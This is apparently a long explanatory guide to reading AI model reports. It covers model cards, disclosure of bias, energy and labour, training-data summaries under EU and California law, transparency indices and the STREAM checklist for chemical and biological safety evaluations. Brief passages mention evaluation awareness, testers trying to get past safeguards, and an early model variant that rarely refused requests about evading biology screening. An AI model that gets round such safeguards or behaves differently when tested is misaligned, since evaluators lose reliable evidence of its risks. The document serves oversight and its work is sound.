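A small card also favours findings that can be expressed as a number. Campsie and colleagues point out that dangerous capabilities, general behaviour and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is in a test) are much harder to compare than coding or maths scores. Longer cards don't fully solve the problem. Some developers fill them with benchmarks and others with safety tests. Companies run the same benchmark with different settings, and many scores are now so close to the maximum that small differences mean little. Some models also have little documentation to summarise. No Grok model had an extensive card until Grok 4.6 in August 2026. The trading cards are a reasonable way to choose which full reports to read, but a hospital could not use one to decide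 whether to install a model.

Google takes a less drastic approach and publishes two documents. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Argon's general release on 13 October, and the company wrote a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for the model. Together they have 231 pages, no fewer than Anthropic's single card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which has at least 210, but a newcomer can start with a short, complete document. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, calls such documents "simple, structured overviews". Argon's covers intended uses, benchmark scores, limits and a summary of the tests for severe risks.

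The short document leaves out the evidence behind its conclusions. In the Argon card, for example, Google writes that the results of red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, "satisfied required launch thresholds". A reader can't tell from that sentence how many attacks succeeded or how many Google would have accepted. Someone who stops after 14 pages knows what the company concluded but has little means of questioning it. A single long card avoids splitting the material between documents, and readers can search all of it at once, but they have to find the important pages unaided.

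Readers can take a middle course by using the safety report's contents pages to choose what to read. Google ends its assessments of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, safeguards and loss of control with separate conclusions. Those conclusions, the executive summary and the general pages on outside testing come to about 13 pages. With the model card, that makes 27 pages, which most people can read in an hour. Some headings also give a result, which helps a lay reader more than a heading such as "CCL Assessment". Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in a heading on page 74, and in another on page 76 it reports that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

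A short card is a poor substitute for a full report. When Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found its information on safety tests "meager". By November 2025, Google was publishing a separate safety document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), for its next major model. Specialists often want more than a short document offers. For example, thezvi called OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which is shorter than Anthropic's cards, "stingy". A short card and a longer report can together serve general readers and specialists, if the longer one has the detail specialists want.

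### Bias, privacy, labour, energy and cost

General readers often have questions that neither a short card nor a long one answers. They may want to know whether a model works worse for some groups of people, whether it could reveal private information, who labelled its training data and on what terms, or how much electricity it took to build.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how often developers deal with such subjects. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing models. They also collected 248 later sources, including peer-reviewed papers and public rankings. Of these, outsiders alone produced 211 and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

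The team then scored the material from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics. A developer that reported nothing on a topic got 0. A vague statement that the company checks for a problem got 1, a concrete result with little explanation got 2, and a result with enough detail to understand it got 3. For energy and financial cost, the scorers also accepted information about hardware and resources. One person scored most items, and a second independently scored 390 of them to test how far the two agreed.

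Weighting the study's quarterly figures by the number of models gives these yearly averages for the release reports:

| Topic | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January–September 2025 (47) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
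| Energy and emissions | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Financial cost | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Since 2022, every topic has averaged below 1, the score for a vague mention. Labour scores lowest, and only about 15 of the 186 reports covered it at all. The score for energy has fallen the most. New companies that never reported on energy could explain some of that drop, so Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developer. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The team saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

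The decline is uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the average for bias rose to 1.09, the highest since early 2023, while the average for energy fell from 0.27 to 0.18. That quarter includes only 11 models, so a few detailed reports could account for the rise.

Outside evaluators averaged 2.64 in the study's headline comparison, far above the developers' 0.77. (The release reports alone average about 0.56, so the developers' figure presumably includes some of their later material.) Part of this gap comes from the study's method. The study included each outside paper because it evaluated one of the seven topics, which made a zero on that topic unlikely, while a developer got a zero for each topic it skipped. The comparison shows that outsiders explain their tests well when they run them, but not that they cover every model. Most of their attention goes to well-known American and Chinese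 models.

Among the 16 developers in the study's main table, Google had the highest average, 1.30, followed by Meta with 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74. Anthropic averaged 0.51 and scored zero for energy and labour, although its cards are the longest on average in the Free Systems collection, so a long report may not cover these subjects. DeepSeek, which discloses few safety results, scored slightly above OpenAI because it did well on financial cost. Reports like the one on DeepSeek-V3, which gives the computing time used for training, earn such scores.

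These scores have two main limits. Reuel and colleagues assessed whether developers reported something and in how much detail, but not how good the tests were. They also finished collecting data in October 2025, before any of the 2026 cards came out. Some of those cards do cover some of these topics. For example, the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes tests of political bias and a passage on paid raters. Some of the researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the study. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to that work.

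### Why developers leave these subjects out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers anonymously in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One from a commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company plays down bias in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

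Others gave practical reasons. Bias depends heavily on context, and one interviewee knew of no suitable tests for it. New methods take a long time to design, and one non-profit developer lacked the staff to design them. Sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to define and partly because companies already treat offensive output as a risk to their reputation.

Ten interviews can't establish how common each motive is, but the scores help distinguish developers who can't report from those who won't. Reuel and colleagues attribute the thin reporting on privacy and labour largely to a lack of reliable methods. That explanation is weaker for energy, because developers reported on it in some detail in 2022 and then largely stopped. Emissions are still hard to measure, though. One interviewee complained that some firms that rent out computing power won't disclose even the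 postcode of their data centre, which matters because the emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on where the power comes from.

Researchers can test a model for bias or unequal performance by questioning it themselves, so if a report omits these results, independent studies may provide them. But nobody outside the company can work out from the model's answers how many people labelled its data, in which countries or for what pay. A buyer who cares about labour or energy has to ask the developer, and could make an answer a condition of the contract.

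Some relevant information appears outside model reports, because a developer can learn how people use a model only after releasing it. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and what that may mean for jobs, but still can't tell how common harms and serious incidents are.

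The review rates the leading organisations' progress as "significant" on sharing usage information and "moderate" on incidents, user feedback and research into social effects. It rates the rest of the field's progress on incidents as only "limited". The published summary rates the others' progress on usage as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another, so comparing the two groups on usage needs care. Developers publish figures on child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other misuse remains unknown.

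Partnership on AI found the same gap on labour as Reuel and colleagues did. Developers warn about risks to entry-level jobs and changing demands for skills, but they have published no research on the abuse of workers or on how they source the labour behind their models. Some developers publish figures on their environmental impact, but each measures it differently. Until they agree on a standard, a buyer can't use those figures to tell which of two models consumes less energy.

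## Finding out what the model was trained on

Outsiders can't tell from a model's answers what work data labellers did, which websites the developer copied, whether it paid for the books it used, or whether it trained the model on customers' conversations. Frontier developers cover all this in a few sentences of their model reports. California and the European Union now require separate documents on training data. These often contain more than the model report, though much less than a few smaller developers have chosen to publish.

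### Nine things to look for

An author needs a list of sources to find out whether the developer copied her work. If the list also gives the amount of each kind of material, a buyer can use it to judge whether the training data included much in the buyer's field or language. Anyone who asks the model about recent events needs to know what dates the data covers. The buyer's lawyers will want to know what the developer licensed and what it used without permission, because a copyright suit could disrupt the product.

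People whose personal details appear online may want to know whether the developer collected those details. Users may want to know whether the developer trained on their conversations and how they can refuse. *Synthetic data*, which other models generated, can pass on those models' mistakes, so it helps to know which models they were. Researchers look for what the developer filtered out, such as illegal images or questions from the benchmarks on which it later reports scores. Another subject is the people who wrote and labelled examples, including where they live, what they earned and what instructions they had.

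### The passage in the model report

In a typical passage from the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that it trained the model on a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Its cleaning methods included removing duplicates and classifying the material.

For Opus 5.5, Anthropic publishes nearly the same two sentences on its Transparency Hub and adds user data to the list of sources. The sentences give the broad kinds of source and two cleaning methods, but no amounts, dates, or names of datasets, licensors or other models. OpenAI's card for Astra has one sentence on training data.

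The wording also differs between models. Anthropic lists user data for Opus 5.5 without qualification, but writes that the mix for Sonnet 5.5, released the same month, "may also include" it. For Haiku 5.5, in October, Anthropic dropped the "may". Nobody outside the company can tell whether the training data differed or only the wording did.

### What the European form adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the summary is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Developers must fill in a form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline". They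 tick a size band for each type of data and describe their public and private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. They also explain how they respect copyright owners' opt-outs and remove illegal content.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The blogger Maynard notes that models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The approach of enforcement probably prompted some filings. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July.

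The table compares Anthropic's two sentences on Opus 5.5 with two completed forms, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Subject | Opus 5.5, two sentences | Opus 5, EU form | Astra, EU form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Broad kinds only | Common Crawl named; no crawled websites | Common Crawl named; no crawled websites |
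| Amounts | Nothing | Over 10 trillion tokens and 1 billion images | The same, plus over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Dates | Nothing | Crawled March 2024 to July 2026 | Crawled about March 2013 to May 2026; some other data up to 6 August |
| Licences and copyright | Nothing | Has commercial licences; no licensor named | Ticks "other"; no partner named |
| Personal data | Nothing beyond "user data" | Nothing beyond user data | Filters reduce it; no figures |
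| Synthetic data | Used; models not named | Types of model only | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 named; others not |
| User data | Used | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions with users' permission | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs |
| Filtering | Two methods | General methods; no amounts removed | General methods and a US government list of piracy sites; no amounts removed |
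| People | Nothing | Nothing on who supplied preference data | "Experienced professionals"; no numbers, pay or countries |

The forms clearly improve on the two sentences, but several answers are less informative than they look. Both companies tick the highest band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. The same band would cover DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a hundred times as much.

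The Astra form's answers about user data are easy to misread. OpenAI answers "no" when asked whether it trained Astra on interactions with the model itself, but "yes" to the next question, which covers the company's other products. The second answer is the relevant one for anyone who used ChatGPT before Astra came out and did not opt out.

The form has a field for the most relevant domain names the developer crawled. OpenAI lists categories instead, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. Anthropic does much the same and adds that the sites include ones ending in .com, .org and .net, which does little to identify them. Website owners can at least learn the names of the crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, and opt out of future crawling.

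The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has checked these forms systematically. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated editions, without saying which edition they used. If they had named the edition, an author could look up whether it included her pages. The group also criticises phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether a company filtered a particular model's data.

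AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covered 80 summaries as of October 2026 or later. It grades them from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has more than a C+ on either scale. Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Opus 5 has a C and a D+. The grades are the researchers' judgements against the aims of the law, so a summary with a D+ isn't necessarily illegal. The EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

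The Lab also lists 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, that need a summary according to its preliminary analysis but have none it could find. Some may be covered by a related model's form, and others may have summaries that are hard to find. Google, Anthropic and Mistral put their summaries on separate pages that the researchers say they found almost by accident. The quickest way to find a summary is through the links on the Lab's list.

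### California's twelve topics

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, including free ones, that were released since the start of 2022 and are available to Californians (*California Civil Code section 3111*). Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for downloadable models, so it applies to many more developers than SB 53 does.

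The summary has to address twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
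- how and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

The California list covers eight of the nine subjects above, omitting the people who labelled the data. It requires more information about personal data than the European form does, but developers have answered it in less detail. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported in January that the first filings gave only general descriptions and disclosed nothing close to what the companies consider competitively sensitive.

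OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. OpenAI says that its datasets contain "trillions of tokens", that they may include copyrighted material and personal information, and that it began collecting data in about 2018. But on the Astra form, it dates its crawled data from about March 2013, before the company existed. Both dates could be right if the crawled data includes pages that someone else had saved earlier, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document. It also says that it first used its datasets in 2021, a year after it published the GPT-3 paper. Perhaps it counted only systems that the law covers.

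Anthropic's filing is longer. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston calls it possibly the best among its peers but argues that it still falls short of the statute. His claim that the filing is AI-generated is based on a commercial detector, and matters less than his objections to the content, which readers can compare with Anthropic's European form. In the California filing, Anthropic gives the size of the datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thought was too low by a factor of at least ten thousand. He was probably right, because Anthropic later ticked "more than 10 trillion" on the European form for Opus 5, and 10 trillion is ten thousand billion.

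Johnston also noticed that the filing does not mention books, although Anthropic had hired someone in 2024 to buy and scan them on a huge scale. On the European form, Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts" under "other sources". It gave a better answer when it had to fill in a separate box than when it could write its own summary. That is a reason for legislators to prefer forms, provided the bands and boxes are narrow enough.

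AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains. Vague filings will probably continue until the state challenges one.

### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's company xAI has also posted a summary, but it is suing to block the law. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to publish trade secrets would take its property without compensation.

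On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his reasoning. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. American courts protect commercial speech less strongly than political speech. He also found nothing in the statute to suggest that California was trying to influence the output of xAI's models.

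The judge accepted that a training dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had argued about AI developers in general, and had not shown that its own datasets differed from its competitors' in a way that deserved protection. Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. Those summaries are so vague that publishing them could hardly have revealed a secret, so the comparison gives California only limited support, though it does show that the two companies believe the law requires little.

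xAI appealed. In July, Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported the state's reply that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in public transparency. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question about a statute whose twelve topics are only a minimum. Popular AI found no decision as of 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the main constitutional questions open.

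### How thirteen companies score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the broadest comparison of what companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of which concern data. Twelve of those cover how the developer acquired the data, three cover how the developer processed it, and five cover properties such as size, languages and subject matter. For example, one indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data, and another is whether it discloses how much labellers earn, where they live and what protections they have. None of the data indicators covers collection dates or personal information.

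Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers wrote reports for the other six from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. They settled the rest by discussion and sent each company its scores. The companies' corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by almost ten points. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company put into answering.

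IBM came first with 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's three editions. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40 and the index's website as 41.

Data was among the weakest areas. Companies averaged 31 percent on how they acquired their data and 15 percent on its properties, and eight of the 13 companies scored zero on properties. Only five disclosed the size of their training data: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. Google satisfied a third of the indicators on acquisition, Anthropic a quarter and OpenAI one in twelve. All three scored zero on properties. Their scores are for Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and o3, models that predate the European forms.

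The average was 17 points higher in 2024, at 58, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the index changed. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept only nine, and they deliberately made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored 14, 14, 26 and 32. Without them the average would be about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 percent the year before to 30 percent.

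Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which are large drops even on a harder test, though Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report. IBM and Writer scored higher than before despite the harder indicators.

### Whether developers could disclose more

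IBM satisfied all 20 data indicators for its Granite 3.3 model, disclosing far more than any frontier developer does. The indicators include describing the data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and giving a third party direct access to it. A full score doesn't quite mean full disclosure, because the researchers generally gave the point when a contract required secrecy and the company said so.

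Smaller organisations also got the best grades on the European forms. Pleias, a French company, got an A+ on both scales for two of its models. Apertus, an open model from the academic Swiss AI Initiative, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, which shows that the form allows a useful answer. OpenAI got a C+ and a D+ on the same form.

These developers can be open about their data more easily than most. A publicly funded academic project has little reason to keep its methods from rivals. IBM sells to businesses, whose lawyers tend to ask about data before they sign, and its models are comparatively small and cheap. The four companies in the index that mainly serve businesses scored around five times as high as the others on the questions about data, computing and other inputs. Yet Amazon, one of those four, scored 17 percent on data acquisition and zero on data properties. Meta,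 DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored low on openness about data, even though they let people download their models. IBM's own record is uneven, as the AI Accountability Lab could not find a European summary for the newer Granite 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 models.

Frontier developers mainly argue that their data is a trade secret. In its appeal, xAI claims that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. IBM's figures lend this some support. The company estimates that one Granite model cost $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data, twice the cost of the final pre-training run. A developer that spends this much on choosing and cleaning data has good reason to keep the details secret.

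But the recipe consists mainly of proportions and filtering methods. A developer could disclose what it paid labellers, whether it used pirated books or which edition of Common Crawl it took without helping rivals much. In their European forms, OpenAI names the commercially available models that generated its synthetic data, while Anthropic names only types of model. Anthropic answers "yes" on whether it licenses material, while OpenAI ticks "other". If each company can safely publish what the other withholds, neither answer is likely to be a vital secret.

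Copyright suits probably explain more of the silence. Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle one, and Wan and colleagues believe that pending lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data. A list of sources would help future plaintiffs. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reported in December that OpenAI's copyright counsel had asked California legislators not to make developers tell rights holders whether their works were in the training data. He argued that companies increasingly work with copyright holders, and that lawmakers should focus on particular uses such as deepfakes.

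Licensing deals with large publishers don't help an illustrator who has no deal and can't find out whether she is owed one. Publishing a list of the training data would carry a real legal risk for the developer, but that is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy. Authors and cautious buyers most need to see the list when it would be most useful to a plaintiff.

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, defend AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. Their strongest example supports a more demanding requirement, that people outside the company be able to examine the data directly. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train one of the first popular image generators, and they could do so only because they had access to the dataset itself. A high-level summary of the kind AB 2013 requires would not have exposed those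 images, and the developer may not have known they were there.

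## Checking a single safety evaluation

Developers devote far more space in their reports to safety tests than to training data, but a reader may still be unable to check any single result. A score of 61 percent on a biology test means little unless the reader knows how many questions the test had, whether the model refused any, and how a biologist would have scored.

STREAM, "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist of this background information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria, in six categories, in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version is for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons and doesn't fully cover red teaming or *uplift studies*, trials that measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. Many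 of the criteria would also suit a cybersecurity benchmark.

### How the grading works

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A developer gets half a point for including everything in the minimum, and a full point for also including all or most of the rest. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper. This rule is strict but sensible, since few readers will look up a separate paper for every test. Developers may withhold dangerous details if an outside body confirms in the report that it has seen them.

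STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer can get full marks for a badly designed test by describing it well enough for an expert to see the flaws. If the developer publishes only the score, even a rigorous test gets a low grade. A high grade also doesn't mean the model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

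No ordinary test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives to each other. Six don't apply to a multiple-choice test, which needs no graders. Three apply only if the test has a human baseline (the score of people with stated expertise on the same test), and two apply only if it has none. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline therefore has to meet 20 criteria. A test with a human baseline and written answers graded by a model has to meet 23.

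| Criterion | What the report should give | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1(i) | The ability tested and the threat it relates to | Taking a score as evidence about a danger the test doesn't cover |
| 1(ii) | Scores that would show the ability is present or absent | Treating a weak hint as proof |
| 1(iii) | A sample question and answer, and how typical they are | Misjudging the test's content or difficulty |
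| 2(i) | Number of questions, and how the developer chose any subset | Trusting a score from too few or hand-picked questions |
| 2(ii) | Answer format and scoring | Confusing an easy format with high ability |
| 2(iii) | Who wrote and checked the answer key | Wrong or ambiguous answers in the key |
| 2(iv-a) | Human graders' number, qualifications and recruitment | Unqualified or unrepresentative graders |
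| 2(iv-b) | Their instructions, and how they settled disagreements | One grader's bias deciding the score |
| 2(iv-c) | How far they agreed | An unclear marking scheme hidden behind one number |
| 2(v-a) | The model used as a grader, and any changes to it | A weak grader, or one that favours its own model family |
| 2(v-b) | Its instructions, and the number of grades per answer | Vague or erratic grading |
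| 2(v-c) | How its grades compare with other graders' | Systematic errors that nobody noticed |
| 3(i) | The exact version tested | Results from a weaker, earlier copy |
| 3(ii) | Active safeguards, attempts to bypass them, refusals | Confusing refusal with inability |
| 3(iii) | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, limits on time and tokens | Confusing a poor set-up with a limit of the model |
| 4(i) | Suitable summary scores, such as the mean and maximum | An average that hides rare dangerous answers |
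| 4(ii) | Margin of error and number of runs | Confusing chance with a real difference |
| 4(iii) | Results under other conditions | Publishing only the most favourable set-up |
| 5(i-a) | Number, expertise and recruitment of the people compared | "Experts" in the wrong subject |
| 5(i-b) | Their scores, and any differences in their test | Comparing results from two different tests |
| 5(i-c) | Their time, resources and incentives | A low human score that makes the model look too dangerous |
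| 5(ii-a) | Why there is no human baseline | Passing off an oversight as a decision |
| 5(ii-b) | Another point of comparison | A score that readers can't interpret |
| 6(i) | The conclusion, and which evidence led to it | A verdict unconnected to the tests |
| 6(ii) | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Moving the goalposts |
| 6(iii) | A forecast for the coming months | Treating a temporary rating as permanent |
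| 6(iv) | Time for staff to consider the results before release | A rushed interpretation |
| 6(v) | Notable doubts and disagreements | A false impression of unanimity |

### What the questions measure

A reader should start with the threat, because the same score can be alarming or irrelevant depending on who might misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example answer for each criterion, and the one for 1(i) describes a small group with about 15,000 dollars and no more than an undergraduate science education, trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique, so a relevant test would cover fixing failed experiments, not the history of genetics.

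The next thing to check is how strong the evidence is. An easy test can help rule out a danger, because a model that fails it probably lacks the ability, but passing it proves little. In the example for 1(ii), science undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower almost certainly can't give expert advice, while one that scores higher needs further testing. The developer should decide what each range of scores means before running the test, so that it can't choose the ranges to suit the result.

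A sample question is often the quickest way to understand a test. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 covers a private 33-question test on biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that readers can't tell whether the questions require the model to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a general summary would earn full marks. Anthropic could have printed one question with the pathogen's name blacked out. This would have carried little risk of *contamination*, the presence of test questions in a later model's training data, because the other 32 would have stayed private.

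If the answer key rejects a correct answer given in different units, a capable model looks weak, and if the key is too lenient, a model can score well by guessing. Developers often save money by having a model grade written answers, but models have been known to give higher marks to answers from their own model family. One remedy is for experts to regrade a random sample, 192 of 1,920 answers in STREAM's example, and for the developer to publish how closely the two sets of grades agree.

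### The same virology test in two formats

The answer format, criterion 2(ii), can change the result. OpenAI's report on o3, a model released in April 2025, included the Virology Capabilities Test. In this test, designed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as its predecessor, o1.

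SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct statement and no others. On this version, SecureBio found a nine-point gain, from 35 percent for o1 to 44 percent for o3, but a reader of the o3 report would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology.

The difference in difficulty comes partly from the odds of guessing correctly. If exactly one of five statements is correct, a random guess is right one time in five. If any combination of one or more could be correct, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess is right about 3 percent of the time. A model that can rule out three wrong statements has a one in two chance of guessing correctly in the easy version and a one in three chance in the hard one.

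Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached saturation, the point at which better models no longer score higher. That is plausible, though OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. Scores can therefore be compared fairly only between models tested in the same format, 59 with 59 or 44 with 35.

OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not warn in the report that the easier format might hide progress. For another benchmark, ProtocolQA, it explained clearly that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with written answers.

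### Drawing out the model's best performance

The third category covers elicitation, and the first thing to check is which version of the model was tested. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why. In the autumn of 2026, SecureBio tested several variants that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the external biology filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests from SecureBio's benchmark on evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every one. A result labelled only "GPT-6.2 Astra, filters off" could therefore come from either variant, and their refusal rates were almost opposite.

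Refusals can also hide knowledge that an attacker who gets around the safeguards could still use. Under criterion 3(ii), the developer should describe which safeguards were on, how hard its testers tried to get past them and how often refusals affected the result. Developers should ideally test both the version with safeguards and a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse, because the helpful-only version doesn't always score higher. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, it scored lower than the version with safeguards, perhaps because the training that removes refusals also damages some of the model's abilities.

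Refusals can also vary from day to day, and a refusal rate measured at launch may be out of date within weeks, which is a reason to look for test dates. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio has begun to run its 542 biology prompts regularly on models from ten developers. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, most models' scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent.

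Criterion 3(iii) covers everything else that affects performance, such as prompts, web search, the number of attempts, limits on reasoning, and the harness, which is the software around the model during the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that scores 47 percent in the standard set-up, 53 percent with additional software, and 64 percent when it also has more time and testers keep the best of five answers. A reader who saw only the first figure would seriously underestimate the model.

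Real corrections can be smaller. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a SecureBio test called World Class Bio from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra could search the web during the test, but the models it was compared with could not. Readers can't notice a mistake like this unless the report lists the tools each model had.

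### How far chance can move a score

A test as short as the 33-question one in the Opus 4 report gives only a rough estimate of a model's accuracy. If a model answers 20 of the questions correctly, its score is 61 percent. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 33), or about 8.5 percentage points. A rough 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 44 to 77 percent.

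This calculation assumes that:

- the questions are a random sample of all the questions that could test the same ability
- success on one question doesn't make success on another more likely
- the model answers each question once
- a bell curve is a good enough approximation for so small a sample

The last assumption makes little difference, because the Wilson method, which suits small samples better, gives a similar range of 44 to 75 percent. The first two matter more. If ten of the questions are about the same pathogen, they partly repeat one another, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

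An interval this wide can make a threshold almost meaningless, because one question can change the verdict. Under the 60 percent threshold in STREAM's example, a model with 20 correct answers would need further tests, while 19 correct answers, or 58 percent, would count as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Repeating the test reduces only part of the uncertainty. Ten runs of the same 33 questions even out the randomness in the model's answers, which is why criterion 4(ii) includes the number of runs, but they don't show how the model would do on other questions. To halve the interval, the developer would need about 132 questions.

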